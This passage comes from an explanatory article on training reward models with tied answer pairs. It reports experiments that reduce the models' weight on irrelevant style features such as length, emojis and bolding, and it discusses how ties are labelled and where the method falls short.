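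The researchers tested this on a new version of the hotel task, in which the small Llama model chose between complete hotel profiles. Without ties, it was right 30.5% of the time when the correlation was reversed. That rose to 74.6% with 500 ties chosen at random from a pool of 2,000, 92.1% with the 500 largest gaps, and 95.3% with the whole pool. These figures aren't comparable with those from the first hotel experiment, because the tasks differ.

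High accuracy on reversed pairs can be misleading, since a model that had learned to dislike large lobbies would also do well on those pairs. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore also reports accuracy with the correlation removed, where neither liking nor disliking large lobbies helps. The selected ties did better there too, at 92.9% compared with 85.7% for random ones.

A second task is closer to formatting in chatbot answers. It uses existing pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer, and the safe answer always wins. The researchers inserted up to eight blue diamond emojis into each answer, usually more in the safe one. Each tie compares a safe answer with the same answer without its diamonds. On pairs where the unsafe answer usually had more diamonds, 500 selected ties gave an accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 59.3% for random ties. With all 2,000 ties, however, accuracy on pairs that resembled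 the training data fell from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the model relied less on a cue that still predicted the winner there.

The evidence is mixed on whether developers can correct a finished model by training it further with ties. In both tasks, further training raised accuracy on reversed pairs, and with only 100 ties it worked better than retraining from scratch. But the model's scores remained at least as sensitive to the irrelevant features as before, so a model can choose correctly more often while still relying on style. Retraining from scratch with all 2,000 ties almost eliminated this sensitivity.

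### Who decides that two answers are tied

Tie training depends on someone recognising that two answers are equally good, which is hard when either might contain a hidden error. But the match may not need to be exact. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, the tied answers differed slightly in quality and typically about seven times as much in style, and training on them still sharply reduced the weight on style. Labelling ties at random can also weaken the weight on quality, because the better answer loses half the time, but only slightly if the differences in quality are small.

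Developers can also create tied answers instead of looking for them. If a program removes the bolding from an answer, both versions contain the same claims, true or false, so nobody needs to check them. But the two versions are tied only if the bolding didn't help the reader. A developer who removes a helpful table and treats the two versions as equally good will teach the model to undervalue such tables.

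The researchers who proposed tie training warn against asking raters who recognise a near-tie to say which answer is slightly better. Raters might be able to tell, and their label seems to contain more information than a coin toss, but the slightly better answer is hard to identify, so a rater's taste in style can easily decide the choice. Training on such choices can increase the style weight.

In the worked example, adding 43 near-ties with random labels reduces the length weight from 0.69 to 0.39. If the raters instead pick a winner in each of those pairs, and again choose the longer answer 75% of the time, the weight rises to about 0.86.

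A judge who is swayed by style can also call unequal answers tied. Suppose a judge likes long answers so much that 200 extra words make up for one unit of quality. This judge will call two answers tied if one is one unit worse but 200 words longer. The reward model in the worked example scores the better answer 1.0 points higher. Random labels on such false ties would shrink that lead, and training on enough of them would teach the model the judge's trade-off. The simulation with imperfect ties doesn't cover this case, because its errors were as likely to favour one style as the other.

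Training on false ties can still improve a reward model. If 340 extra words make up for one unit of quality in the model's scores, but a more careful judge would need 1,000, that judge's ties would reduce the model's length bias. Tie training can therefore reduce a bias that came from hurried raters if someone with more time checks the ties, but it can't remove a bias that the checker shares. This limit matters for confident tone, because a persuasive error may mislead careful judges too.

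Developers may be able to use the ties that ordinary raters declare, depending on how those raters treat style. A rater who considers length only when two answers seem equal in substance can declare a tie instead, and that tie should be fairly reliable. But if a rater gives extra credit for length in every comparison, many of their ties will be false, because they will declare a tie when the longer answer is worse but its length makes up for it. Public votes contain many ties that developers could use, but someone would need to check a sample for hidden errors and see whether the longer answer is usually worse.

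The experiments don't show how well tie training works on ordinary preference data. In each task, the researchers created the irrelevant correlation themselves, so they knew which choices were correct and could make ties that differed only in the features they wanted to change. The main language model had about one billion parameters. *Selective Tie Learning* also tested Qwen3-4B, a larger model from another family. With 500 ties and the correlation reversed, selected ties gave 62.6% on hotels and random ties gave 27.2%, but the researchers ran this test only once.

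Moya and colleagues reply that they need this control to test the mechanism, because substance and style are hard to separate in real data. They also argue that developers don't have to identify every cue, since ties that happen to differ in many features can reduce the weight on all those features. That would be a major advantage over remedies that deal only with length, but the language-model experiments didn't test it, because the researchers already knew which features were irrelevant.

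A more realistic test would start with human choices and add ties between answers and copies padded with restatements of their own points. Researchers could train one reward model with these ties and another without them, then compare them on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. They could also check whether the model trained with ties became less sensitive to bullet points or confident wording, which the padding didn't deliberately change.
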